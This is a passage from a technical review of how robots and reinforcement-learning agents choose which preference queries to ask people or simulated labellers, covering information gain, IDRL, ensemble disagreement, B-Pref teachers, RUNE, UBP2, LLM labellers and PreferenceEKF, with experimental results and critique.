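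The simulated users also made fewer mistakes on information-gain queries than on volume-removal queries, especially early on. Most of this improvement came from dropping volume removal, which selects for close calls, since random queries were nearly as easy to answer as information-gain queries.

In some runs, users could also answer "about equal". With the team's setting, a user shown two identical trajectories gives this answer 46% of the time. Identical trajectories are then no longer the best query under volume removal, but they come close. They remove 0.64 of the volume on average, and the maximum for three possible answers is 0.67. The option improved both methods, and information gain still performed better.

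The last tests had human participants, 15 for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method had produced each one. After each question, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose. They rated the information-gain questions significantly easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart with information gain, and this difference was significant for driving and tossing.

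For those two tasks, participants then compared two final trajectories, one optimised for each learned reward, and significantly preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). This is stronger evidence than the ease ratings because it concerns the behaviour people wanted. Its main limit is that volume removal was the only alternative participants saw. They had also ranked the features before they started, to encourage consistent answers, which probably made them more like the user the method assumes.

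### When to stop asking

Information gain can also determine when the robot stops asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues score each query by its expected information gain minus a penalty, such as one for the user's time. The robot asks the query with the highest score and stops once the highest score is negative.

They argue for stopping there because information has diminishing returns. On average, a question asked after other answers have come in teaches no more than it would now. If even the best question now would teach too little to justify the effort of answering it, a longer list of questions isn't worthwhile either. In simulation, the rule ended the questioning close to the best point on all four tasks. The rule requires a decision about how many bits of information justify a minute of a person's time, and the team set this figure by first simulating 100 other users. In one version,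 they assumed that queries took less effort when the two trajectories differed mainly in one feature, because people may find such pairs easier to interpret.

The proof covers lists of questions fixed in advance, and a robot that chooses each question based on earlier answers can sometimes do better by continuing. Suppose a user cares only about speed or only about distance, and wants either more or less of it. Until the robot knows which one matters, a question about speed yields half a bit, because half of such users would answer at random. Once it knows, a question about the one that matters yields a full bit. Suppose each of these questions carries a penalty of 0.6 bits, and a question that reveals which one matters yields 1 bit with a penalty of 1.01. At the start, every question's penalty exceeds its information gain, so the robot stops under the rule. If it had instead asked which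 one matters, at a net loss of 0.01 bits, and then asked the right follow-up, it would have gained 0.39 bits overall.

### Information about which policy is best

The methods described so far try to learn all the weights equally well. That can waste questions, because some parts of the reward function make no difference to what the robot should do. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot has only four moves, and only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and miss the pear, but one collects the apple and the other the corn. The choice of route therefore depends only on the apple and the corn, but a method that tries to learn the whole reward function asks about all four foods.

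Their method, IDRL, seeks information about the difference in return between policies that could still be optimal. (A policy's return is the total reward it is expected to collect.) It works as follows:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and train a policy on each. These are the candidate policies, five of them in most of the experiments.
2. Run each candidate and record how often it visits each state. Its return is the sum of the states' rewards weighted by these frequencies.
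3. Find the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
4. Choose the query whose answer should reduce that uncertainty most.
5. Update the reward model with the answer, refresh the candidates and repeat. At the end, train the final policy on the average reward function.

States that both policies visit equally often cancel out of the difference in reward. If the rewards of the apple and the corn are independent and each has a variance of 1, the difference in reward between the two routes has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple reduces this variance to 1, but an exact rating of the cherry leaves it at 2, even if the cherry's reward is by far the most uncertain of the four.

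Lindner and colleagues considered instead seeking information about which policy is best. This would require a probability distribution over all policies, which is intractable in general, and it would use up questions on distinguishing policies that are almost equally good.

In the earlier example of four responses, if the two good responses are the candidate policies, IDRL would select the poor pair for comparison, because that comparison gives more information about which good response is better than comparing the good responses directly. If the disagreements about the two pairs were unrelated, IDRL would select the good pair instead.

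All the experiments used simulated answers. The largest gains came in a task where a robot must move along a 13-cell corridor and stop at a goal. The labeller rates short clips instead of comparing them, and the reward is a weighted sum of 39 features. The figures below are regrets after 20 queries. Regret is how much lower the learned policy's return is than that of a policy trained on the true reward. Swimmer and Ant are two simulated robots.

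| Selection rule | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement (looks for the highest-rated clip) | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, candidates chosen once at the start | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, candidates refreshed after every query | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Plain information gain did no better than random choice here. It spread its questions over the whole corridor, including places the current policies never reached. IDRL began with clips near the starting position and moved to clips farther along as its policy learned to travel further.

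The two IDRL rows differ in whether the candidate policies are fixed at the start or refreshed. In this Gaussian model, an answer changes the estimated rewards, but the remaining uncertainty depends only on which questions the system has asked, so answers can influence the next query only through the candidate policies. With fixed candidates, the system could have chosen all 20 questions beforehand, and it still beat every baseline. Refreshing the candidates accounts for the rest of the improvement, but also for much of the computing time. A Swimmer run took about 40 hours with constant refreshing and 20 without, while the baselines took two to three.

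IDRL's advantage was smaller elsewhere. In the driving task, where the queries were comparisons between trajectories, it only slightly outperformed plain information gain. That baseline differs from Bıyık and colleagues' rule because Lindner and colleagues, to keep the mathematics exact, treat each comparison as a noisy measurement of the reward gap, with the same noise level for every pair. Information gain then reduces to choosing the pair with the most uncertain gap and no longer penalizes hard questions. Lindner and colleagues also tried volume removal and found that it often got stuck.

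A version of IDRL with a neural reward model learned eight standard movement tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo from 1,400 comparisons. On average across the tasks, it learned good policies faster than plain information gain or random choice, but the results varied. It was clearly ahead on Hopper, about level on Walker2d and worse than random choice on HalfCheetah, the only task the team had used to tune its settings. With five runs per task, some of this spread may be chance. The team suspected that much of it came from which clips were available to compare, since IDRL also drew clips from its candidate policies and the baselines couldn't.

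In the small test environments, IDRL found better policies than the baselines even though its reward estimates usually had a larger average error over all states. The error was larger because IDRL ignored states that didn't matter for the choice of policy. This is sensible for one robot in one environment, but Lindner and colleagues warn that the method may not be best for a reward model that has to generalise. A chatbot's reward model has to generalise because it must score answers to new prompts.

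### From a few features to a neural network

The information-gain formula and the reason for avoiding near-ties also apply to neural reward models, but sampling from the posterior takes more computation. Zhou and Biyik explain that the earlier work used low-dimensional models because the formula needs these samples, and that ensembles became the usual substitute for posterior sampling with neural reward models. IDRL needs still more computation because each candidate is a policy that must be trained. With only three extra policies, the neural version took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 20 for the baselines. Applying the same procedure to a language model would mean fine-tuning several copies.

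The assumption that the learner has the right features is less visible but may matter more. In the simulations by Bıyık and colleagues and in the corridor task, the true reward was a weighted sum of exactly the features the learner had. It was therefore always among the candidates, so these results can't show what happens when people care about something the features leave out. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues relaxed the assumption in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) by replacing the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, which can represent non-linear rewards. A neural network can learn its own features, but the neural version of IDRL holds them fixed when it estimates uncertainty in the last layer. MacKay's warning about a true model that lies outside the candidates therefore still applies.

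One way around the sampling problem is to use a small model to choose the questions and a larger one to learn from the answers. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with richer answers in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*. The user watches a single trajectory and says how to improve it, for example by asking the robot to keep farther from the stove. Before any user is involved, the system learns to place trajectories and sentences in a common space by training on pairs of trajectories, each with a sentence describing how the two differ. Adding the user's sentence to a trajectory in that space gives an imagined, better trajectory. The reward network then learns to score the imagined trajectory above the one the user saw.

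The system assumes that reward is linear in this learned space and samples the reward weights using a Laplace approximation. It then picks the trajectory whose verbal feedback should be most informative. Because there are many possible sentences, one answer can carry more than one bit of information. In two simulated robot-arm tasks, choosing trajectories this way led to faster learning than choosing them at random. It did about as well as or slightly better than two ensemble methods, one based on information gain and the other on the variance of the predicted reward. Hirota and colleagues suggest that the ensemble members were too similar to help much.

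Two of their studies, each with ten people and a real robot arm, allow a rough comparison between changing the kind of feedback and changing the selection rule. Replacing pairwise comparisons with typed corrections, worded as if spoken, raised average survey scores by 23.9% and cut the time per query by 11.3%, although more people called the comparisons convenient (eight versus six). Choosing trajectories by information gain instead of at random raised survey scores by 8.31%. Users also rated the resulting robot behaviour higher, but not significantly (p < 0.33). The robot had only 32 trajectories to show and asked 20 questions, so random selection would have covered many of the same trajectories.

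## Ensemble disagreement in simulated control

Christiano and colleagues had no short list of hand-designed features, so they needed to estimate a neural network's uncertainty, and they chose a method that took little computation. They trained three reward networks, each on its own random sample of the answers collected so far. To choose queries, the system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and sent people those on which the networks' predictions varied most. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes both this rule, called disagreement sampling, and random choice as widely used in later work.

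Christiano and colleagues tested the disagreement rule, which later became the default, by replacing it with random choice. They used an error-free simulated labeller, with 700 answers and five runs per task for simulated robots, and about 5,500 answers and three runs per game for Atari. In this first test, the rule had no consistent advantage over random choice, and they reported that on some tasks "it actually impairs performance". They called disagreement "a crude approximation" to uncertainty.

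They would have preferred to choose queries by the expected value of information, but left this to future work. This criterion is stricter than information gain because an answer has value only if it is likely to change what the agent does, and that value depends on how much the change is worth. IDRL, from the previous section, comes closer to this criterion.

The timing of the queries had a clearer effect. When Christiano and colleagues made all the queries at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so its rallies went on indefinitely.

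Better query selection could also save only a limited amount of money. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labels at the US minimum wage, so halving the number of labels would have saved $18.

### Teachers that make mistakes

Many later experiments used a more efficient training loop called *PEBBLE* (2021). Before the first query, the agent practises on its own and earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so the first clips show varied behaviour instead of the twitching of an untrained robot. Whenever the reward model changes, the system rescores all of the agent's stored experience so that the agent can keep learning from it under the new reward.

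*B-Pref* used PEBBLE to compare selection rules. The benchmark has two walking tasks, one with a two-legged robot and one with a four-legged robot called Quadruped, and two robot-arm tasks from a collection called Meta-World. Its labellers, known in this literature as scripted teachers, are programs that can read the true reward. Five of the six depart from perfect judgement in some way:

| Teacher | How it answers |
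|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher reward |
| Stoc | Picks at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Picks the worse clip 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

For the Myopic teacher, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about two-thirds of the weight. The thresholds for Skip and Equal are 10% of what the current policy earns on average over a clip, so they rise as the agent improves.

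PEBBLE did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On Quadruped, it did better with Skip and Equal than with Oracle. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) covers the same kinds of teacher. On one task with 1,000 queries, PEBBLE scored 0.86 with an error-free teacher, 0.73 with a short-sighted one, 0.53 with one that made mistakes and 0.48 with a noisy one. With an error-free teacher and only 500 queries, it scored 0.56, so the mistakes lowered the score about as much as losing half the labels. Information theory predicts a similar loss. An answer with a 10% chance of being wrong carries at most 0.53 bits, so 1,000 of them carry at most as much information as about 530 perfect answers. However, the scores varied a lot between runs, so the close match may be partly luck.

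*B-Pref* compared six selection rules on Quadruped, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries and ten runs each:

- uniform random choice;
- disagreement among three reward networks;
- entropy, which picks the pairs whose winner a single network finds hardest to predict;
- coverage, which spreads the queries out so that no candidate pair is far from a chosen one;
- two hybrids, which shortlist pairs by disagreement or entropy and then spread out the final choice.

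Disagreement and entropy gave the best results. Coverage did no better than random choice and took longer to compute.

The success of entropy is surprising because it favours near-ties, the same flaw Houlsby and colleagues found in maximum entropy sampling. The flaw matters less with the Oracle and Equal teachers. Oracle gives the correct answer even when two clips are almost equal. With no label noise to subtract, information gain equals the uncertainty about the answer, so the least predictable comparison is the most informative. A tie from the Equal teacher is also informative, because it means that the two rewards are close. With this teacher and 2,000 queries, the uncertainty-based rules received more ties than the others and still achieved higher returns.

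Stoc would answer many of the same near-ties almost at random, so entropy should lose much of its advantage with that teacher. Disagreement should lose less, because it skips pairs that all three networks predict to be near-ties. An experiment that uses only an error-free teacher can't show this difference.

Scripted teachers also differ from people in ways these six don't capture. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, human answers were usually between 50% and 100% as useful as simulated ones. On the Ant task, human feedback worked better than simulated feedback, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. *Preference Transformer* (2023) compared human and scripted answers, found that they often disagreed, and warned that tests with scripted teachers can mislead. Some of its baseline methods did better with scripted teachers than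 with people on easy tasks such as walking.

### Uncertainty as a guide for the agent

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used the same disagreement to steer the agent towards behaviour worth asking about. Their method, RUNE, trains the agent on

reward = ensemble mean + β × ensemble standard deviation.

The second term, a bonus for uncertainty, is small and fades during training. The networks' outputs lie between −1 and 1 and β starts at 0.05, so the bonus never goes much above 0.05. Liang and colleagues tried three decay rates, which halve β after roughly 700, 7,000 or 70,000 training steps.

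The RUNE experiments used a version of PEBBLE that already chose its queries by disagreement, so the comparison isolates the effect of RUNE's exploration bonus. On six Meta-World tasks with an error-free teacher, the final success rate was at least as high with RUNE as without it at every query budget. RUNE raised it from 80% to 100% on Sweep Into with 10,000 queries, and from 64% to 80% on Door Unlock with 2,500.

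Each figure is an average of only five runs. Four perfect runs and one complete failure would give PEBBLE's result on Sweep Into, a mean of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A single run could account for the whole 20-point difference, so the consistency across tasks is better evidence than any one result. Bonuses that did not use the reward model, such as one for visiting unfamiliar states, also helped PEBBLE, though less than RUNE did, so part of RUNE's benefit may come simply from more varied behaviour.

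Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, extended the idea to an agent that plans ahead. The agent learns a dynamics model, which predicts how its actions will change its surroundings, and a value model, which predicts the reward it will collect beyond the end of its plan. At each step, it:

1. imagines the results of many possible sequences of actions;
2. scores each sequence by its predicted reward and final value, plus a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, the dynamics and the value, each estimated with an ensemble;
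3. takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

UBP2 chooses queries "optimistically" by ranking pairs across all stored experience and favouring those with both high predicted reward and high reward uncertainty. Once it has used up its queries, a learned policy replaces the planner.

Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten Meta-World tasks and averaged the success rate over a million steps of training, so methods that learned earlier scored higher. UBP2 scored 76.1%, compared with 60.8% for RUNE and 61.6% for Meta-Reward-Net, neither of which uses a planner. The same planner without any of the uncertainty components scored 62.6%, only slightly better than RUNE, so most of UBP2's lead came from its use of uncertainty. The lead was largest on Drawer Open, where UBP2 scored 77.7% and the next best method scored 43.7%. RUNE did better on Coffee Button (90.4% to 86.2%).

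To find out which components mattered, they removed them one at a time:

| Component removed | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1 |
| Bonus for reward uncertainty | 75.5 |
| Bonus for value uncertainty | 74.3 |
| Bonus for dynamics uncertainty | 69.8 |
| Optimistic choice of queries | 69.3 |
| All four | 62.6 |

The bonus for reward uncertainty, which UBP2 shares with RUNE, made almost no difference once the agent also sought out uncertain dynamics. The gap of 0.6 points could easily be chance, given five runs per task and standard errors that often exceed ten points on a single task. Reward uncertainty may have been more useful for choosing queries, but the optimistic rule also favours high predicted reward, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

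Optimistic choice also outperformed both disagreement and entropy on difficult tasks. Entropy averaged a 0.1% success rate on Door Open, despite its strong results on Quadruped. A likely reason is that most of a robot arm's early clips are failures, and learning which of two failures is slightly better provides little information about how to open a door. Label noise can't be the cause, because Nabail and colleagues generated the answers from the true reward.

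### Questions about abandoned behaviour

Favouring high predicted reward also moves queries towards behaviour the agent is likely to adopt, and several papers argue that disagreement sampling lacks this focus. PEBBLE keeps clips from every stage of training. If only the most recent tenth resembles what the agent does now, a randomly chosen pair has a 1% chance of containing two relevant clips. Picking the pairs with the most disagreement may not help, because the networks may disagree most about behaviour the agent has given up.

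*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared PEBBLE with clips chosen at random, by ensemble disagreement, and by the paper's proposed rule, which picks recently collected clips. Existing rules often chose clips that the current policy would be unlikely to produce, and the paper attributes their inefficient use of feedback to this mismatch.

Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, also choose clips that are probable under the current policy, but they warn that doing only this makes the guidance too local. The model overfits to early feedback and overestimates how good some behaviour is. Their method, PoLiCER, therefore occasionally resets both the reward model and the network that estimates future reward, using that network's outputs to decide when. It outperformed existing methods on a range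 of walking and robot-arm tasks.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address the problem that a reward model is reliable on behaviour similar to its labelled clips but can fail on the new behaviour an agent tries as it learns. Errors near the current policy do the most damage because they determine how the agent changes next. Their method sends the agent into thinly sampled regions near its current behaviour, then mixes familiar and unfamiliar clips in its queries. On continuous control tasks, the method used feedback more efficiently than the baselines.

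Zhu and colleagues want good coverage of the area around the current policy. Coverage didn't help in *B-Pref*, but the coverage rule there spread its queries over all the stored clips, including obsolete ones.

These results are evidence against seeking uncertainty wherever it occurs, but they leave open whether it is worth seeking among relevant clips. IDRL's gains in the corridor task suggest that it can be, since IDRL measures information only about policies that might be best. It is also hard to judge how much choosing better queries helps. PoLiCER adds resets and Zhu and colleagues change how the agent explores, so their overall gains don't come from the choice of queries alone.

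### Clips that look alike

A scripted teacher can rank any two clips, however similar, by adding up their true rewards. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested PEBBLE without this advantage by using GPT-4o-mini as the labeller. They converted each clip into a list of coordinates and asked the model which one did better at the task.

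On a task where a robot arm has to press a button, the model agreed with the scripted teacher only 58.2% of the time, and the agent performed poorly throughout training. Tu and colleagues attributed this to pairs of similar failures, a problem they called query ambiguity. In one pair, the arm fails to press the button in either clip. It moves upwards in the first and backwards to the left in the second. The first clip ends with the arm closer to the button, but the movement in the second is smoother. A person would also struggle to say which is better. Some of the apparent errors may therefore arise because the scripted teacher picks a winner even when the difference is trivial.

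If errors are equally likely on every pair, an answer that is right 58.2% of the time carries at most 0.02 bits. A budget of 2,000 such answers would contain about as much information as 40 perfect ones.

Tu and colleagues made two changes. First, they asked the model each question twice, reversing the order of the clips the second time, and discarded the pair if the two answers differed. This raised accuracy to 64.8%, but the agent still didn't learn the task. Second, they had the model write an imagined trajectory that would outperform the better clip, and added the two to the training data as a pair with the imagined one marked as preferred. Accuracy on real pairs rose to 72.3%, or about 0.15 bits per answer, with the same labeller, because the improved agent produced clips that were more varied and easier to judge.

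The full method, RL-SaLLM-F, performed about as well overall as PEBBLE with a scripted teacher on eight Meta-World tasks, though it learned more slowly on some. Success rates were poor without the imagined trajectories on the four tasks tested. An agent using only imagined trajectories learned quickly but later became unstable.

Double-checking discarded 34% to 38% of the pairs on those four tasks. Tu and colleagues also tried labelling these pairs as ties, but this made the reward model worse. Ties helped in *B-Pref* because the Equal teacher declared one only when the true rewards were close. An LLM answers inconsistently when it can't tell which clip is better, even if the clips aren't equally good.

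On Drawer Open, the larger GPT-4o was more accurate than GPT-4o-mini (80.1% compared with 73.9%) and declared more ties (28.5% of pairs compared with 0.8%). It cost $0.081 per query instead of $0.004, or $162 instead of $8 for 2,000 queries. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably be more accurate, but no model can find a meaningful difference between two clips that are equally useless.

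Information-gain rules are supposed to avoid pairs that are hard to judge, but they rely on the reward model to predict which ones are hard. If the reward networks predict a clear winner but the labeller sees two identical failures, the calculation will overestimate how informative the answer will be. *DAPPER* (2025) addresses this by predicting how easily two behaviours can be told apart. It compares the current policy with earlier ones, favouring those that should be easiest to distinguish from it.

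## One selection rule with five estimates of uncertainty

An information-gain rule works from a sample of plausible reward models. If the sample is poor, the rule will pick the wrong pairs even if its formula is sound. In simulated control, the sample was usually a small ensemble. Zhou and Biyik tested how much the sample matters by combining exact information gain with five ways of obtaining plausible reward models. They ran each method twice, once with queries chosen by information gain and once with random queries.

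The experiments used 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of stored trajectories in which simulated robots run, hop, twirl a pen or navigate mazes. Each method starts with eight labelled pairs, then gets labels for 60 more, one at a time, from a pool of 150,000 pairs. The simulated labeller follows the Bradley–Terry formula and picks the worse clip roughly 5% to 15% of the time, depending on the task. The reward model is a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeller's answers on 3,000 held-out comparisons. Always predicting 50% would score −0.69, and a perfect score is 0.

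Four of the methods were already common:

- A deep ensemble trains five networks from different random starting weights.
- Dropout trains one network while randomly switching off 30% of it at each step. It does the same when making predictions, so every pass gives a slightly different reward model.
- The Laplace approximation here covers all of the network's weights, not just the last layer.
- LLMCMC fits one network, then takes a random walk through plausible settings of its last layer, much as the Metropolis–Hastings sampler did for the linear reward models in robotics.

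The fifth, PreferenceEKF, is Zhou and Biyik's own.

### How PreferenceEKF works

The name refers to the extended Kalman filter, which engineers use to track a quantity they can't observe directly, such as an aircraft's exact position, from noisy measurements. Here the reward model's weights are the hidden quantity, and each answer is a measurement.

The filter needs a covariance matrix, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the errors in different weights go together. For a robot with 17 sensor readings, the network has 5,377 weights, so the matrix would have about 29 million entries. PreferenceEKF instead tracks 200 combinations of weights, which takes 40,000 entries. It works as follows:

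1. Fit the network to the eight starting answers by gradient descent, and save 200 snapshots of the weights along the way.
2. Use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the directions in which the weights moved. A point z in this 200-dimensional subspace corresponds to a full network with weights θ = Az + θ*, where A holds the directions and θ* is the last snapshot.
3. Start with a bell curve over z, centred on zero.
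4. Draw 100 values of z, turn each into a full network, and select the pair with the largest information gain.
5. When the answer arrives, compare it with the predicted probability. Move the centre of the bell curve in proportion to the error, and narrow the curve in the directions that the query measured.
6. Return to step 4. The bell curve already reflects the earlier answers, so the system doesn't train on them again.

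The subspace is found by fitting eight answers, but its exact directions seem to matter little. On one walking task, random directions did as well as those from the training path, or better, once there were enough of them. The noise settings matter more. If the initial uncertainty is too large and the assumed label noise too small, the model overfits after a few answers. With the opposite settings, it barely learns.

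The filter assumes the same amount of noise in every answer, partly so that mistaken labels do less damage, but this also makes it discount surprising answers. The size of each update depends on the prediction error times p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. When little uncertainty remains, an answer that contradicts a 99% prediction moves the weights about a thirteenth as much as an answer to a 50–50 question. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, its gradient would be about twice as large as the 50–50 answer's. The filter refines each update over five passes, which may reduce the difference. Some lopsided comparisons have high information gain because of these surprising answers, so the rule may select comparisons for information that the filter doesn't fully use.

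### Chosen queries against random ones

Zhou and Biyik compared whole runs by the area under each learning curve, which is larger when a method learns earlier or finishes better. The p-values come from one-sided tests of whether chosen queries beat random ones.

| Method | Gain from choosing queries | p-value | Active version relative to active PreferenceEKF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | – |
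| LLMCMC | 0.03 | <0.001 | −0.01 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.12 | <0.001 | −0.05 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 | −0.21 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | −0.25 |

Choosing queries by information gain helped the ensemble most. It also helped Laplace and LLMCMC, but not dropout. The ensemble result shows that five separately trained networks were enough for information gain to work in this setting.

PreferenceEKF had the best average score, but its active version didn't significantly outperform its random one. Zhou and Biyik conclude that the two are on par. A real gain of 0.01 is possible, but it would be very small. (They write elsewhere that all five active versions beat their random counterparts, which their own tests don't support for PreferenceEKF or dropout.)

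Combining the two columns of differences shows that PreferenceEKF with random queries scores about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with queries chosen by information gain. When both use random queries, PreferenceEKF scores about 0.16 higher, which is more than the ensemble gains from information-gain selection. PreferenceEKF's sample efficiency therefore comes mainly from how it learns from each answer. Someone already using it could choose pairs at random on these tasks with almost no loss in score.

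Active selection may add so little because PreferenceEKF had less room to improve. Before the first query, it often predicted preferences much better than the other methods, perhaps because it overfitted the eight starting answers less. The discount on surprising answers may also play a part. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Dropout's failure is also hard to interpret, because the model hardly learned the preferences, and a selection rule can't help much in that case. In a separate test with 5 to 150 sampled models, dropout's final score ranged from −0.61 to −0.82, close to the −0.69 of a constant 50% prediction. The ensemble improved from −0.52 with five members to −0.31 with 100, while PreferenceEKF scored −0.22 with five samples and −0.26 with 100. PreferenceEKF also stayed ahead in the main experiment when every method used five models, so its lead didn't depend on having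 a larger sample.

All these answers came from a simulated labeller. Zhou and Biyik also ran one test with stored answers from crowdworkers. In that test, no method predicted preferences well, and none did better by actively choosing queries than by picking them at random, including the ensemble, which had gained a large advantage from choosing queries in simulation. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers had different preferences, which a single bell curve can't represent.

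### Other selection rules

Zhou and Biyik repeated the experiment with ensemble disagreement and with entropy in place of information gain. Information gain worked best overall, followed by disagreement and then entropy. With either alternative, PreferenceEKF and LLMCMC were still the best learners, but neither did better with chosen queries than with random ones. Disagreement did particularly badly for PreferenceEKF on one of the pen tasks and one of the mazes.

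Entropy did well in *B-Pref*, but the labeller there made no random errors. Here the labeller answers near-ties almost at random, so the theory predicts entropy's last place. The comparison didn't include infomax, and the result for disagreement may not apply to infomax, because disagreement ignores how confident each model is.

### Time, policies and harder data

A run with chosen queries took 12 minutes with PreferenceEKF, about an hour with the ensemble, nearly six hours with Laplace and 13 hours with LLMCMC. With 60 queries per run, the average wait between questions is about 12 seconds for PreferenceEKF and 13 minutes for LLMCMC, which is impractical if a person is waiting to answer.

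Most of the difference arises because the other methods retrain on all the earlier answers after each new one. When Zhou and Biyik cut this retraining to match PreferenceEKF's computing budget, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace failed to learn the preferences. LLMCMC still learned them but remained slower.

Zhou and Biyik scored the stored trajectories with each reward model, then trained policies on them by offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from existing data without acting. The policies performed similarly whichever method had supplied the rewards, and matched or came slightly below policies trained on the true reward. This is a lenient test, because the reward can have little effect on offline learning when the stored trajectories come from experts. Still, even dropout's reward models led to similar policies, so a reward model's better likelihood score is weak evidence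 that a robot trained with it will perform better.

PreferenceEKF and LLMCMC learned best on trajectories from real robot arms, where the labels only separated successes from failures. Zhou and Biyik also tried three tasks from V-D4RL, an image-based version of the benchmark. On these tasks, they started from 150 labelled pairs and applied the filter only to the layers that turn image features into a reward. PreferenceEKF did about as well as the ensemble, and choosing queries seemed to help it on average, though the effect varied between tasks.

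### What calibration leaves out

A reward model is well calibrated if the responses it gives a 70% chance of being preferred are preferred about 70% of the time. On one walking task, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods and came second to the active ensemble on the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual answers.

Calibration is useful for predicting preferences, but it can't show whether a system will select good questions. A 50% prediction can be perfectly calibrated both for pairs the model has learned nothing about, which are worth asking about, and for true ties, which aren't. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) found that decision quality depended on how well a method predicted several outcomes jointly, but not significantly on how well it predicted single outcomes.

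The same gap appeared in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), an early study that trained ensembles to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. The combined predictions were well calibrated. To check the uncertainty estimates separately, Gleave and Irving generated new labels from a reward model trained on all the human data, so they knew the exact probability behind each label. They then compared the spread of the ensemble's predictions with its error on each pair.

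The rank correlation was only 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. The ensemble was often wrong where its members agreed. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model, with only the final layer reset at random. Zhou and Biyik's small networks did not share a starting point, which may be why their ensemble was a better guide. Fine-tuning saves labels because the model stays close to what it has already learned, but this can also make its uncertainty harder to detect.

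### Larger reward models for language

The four designs compared in *RewardUQ* were:

- 20 small heads on a frozen language model;
- eight sets of adapters, which are small trainable additions to the language model's own layers;
- 20 random dropout patterns on a model trained with DPO;
- a Bayesian last layer with a Laplace approximation.

The Bayesian layer ranked highest in most settings but fell behind the small heads when the training data came from UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-labelled comparisons. When the base model was a general language model, dropout and the adapters did better than the two designs that kept it frozen. Dropout's reasonably good results here suggest that its failure on D4RL may not apply generally. *RewardUQ* tried dropout rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, whereas Zhou and Biyik used 30% throughout.

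A method ranks higher for being confident when it is right and lower for being confident when it is wrong. A prediction counts as confident if the plausible score ranges of the two responses don't overlap. This is a sensible test for deciding which rewards to trust, but it also counts a known tie as unconfident, even though labelling that pair would add no information. The study didn't test query selection, so it can't show which design would choose queries best.

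*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also tests which scores to trust, but it does so by checking whether the scores a method marks as most certain are the most accurate. Dropout and ensembles generally passed, but their results varied across three datasets.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, did use uncertainty to choose queries. They apply a Laplace approximation to the last layer of a language reward model, which has about 512 weights, and draw one plausible reward model from it. The response that this model scores highest enters the comparison. The rule then scores each possible opponent in two ways:

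- the "sparring" score favours responses likely to win, so that strong responses meet each other;
- the "MaxVar" score is the variance of the predicted chance that the first response beats this opponent.

The rule puts both scores on a common scale and adds them with weights α and 1 − α. At α = 0 it is infomax with one response already fixed, and at α = 1 the variance does not affect the choice of opponent. In the earlier four-response example, MaxVar would always select responses 1 and 2, rather than the two poor responses that plain infomax selects.

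The test used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with another reward model, PairRM, as the labeller. The baseline was standard RLHF with two randomly sampled responses per prompt. The table gives the learned reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons.

| Selection rule | 1,400 answers, mean of three runs (%) | 3,500 answers, one run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 56.1 | 54.9 |
| α = 0 (MaxVar only) | 59.6 | 58.7 |
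| α = 0.2 | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| α = 0.5 | 59.7 | 61.6 |
| α = 0.8 | 57.7 | 61.5 |
| α = 1 (sparring only) | 59.3 | 63.5 |

Every setting beat random pairs at both budgets, but the best value of α is much less certain. With 1,400 answers, MaxVar alone and the equal mixture differ by 0.1 points, which is too small to matter. With 3,500, Cercola and colleagues suggest that sparring did best because exploration is less useful once the reward model has improved. That is plausible, but each setting was run only once and the baseline's accuracy fell with more data, so chance may explain much of the result.

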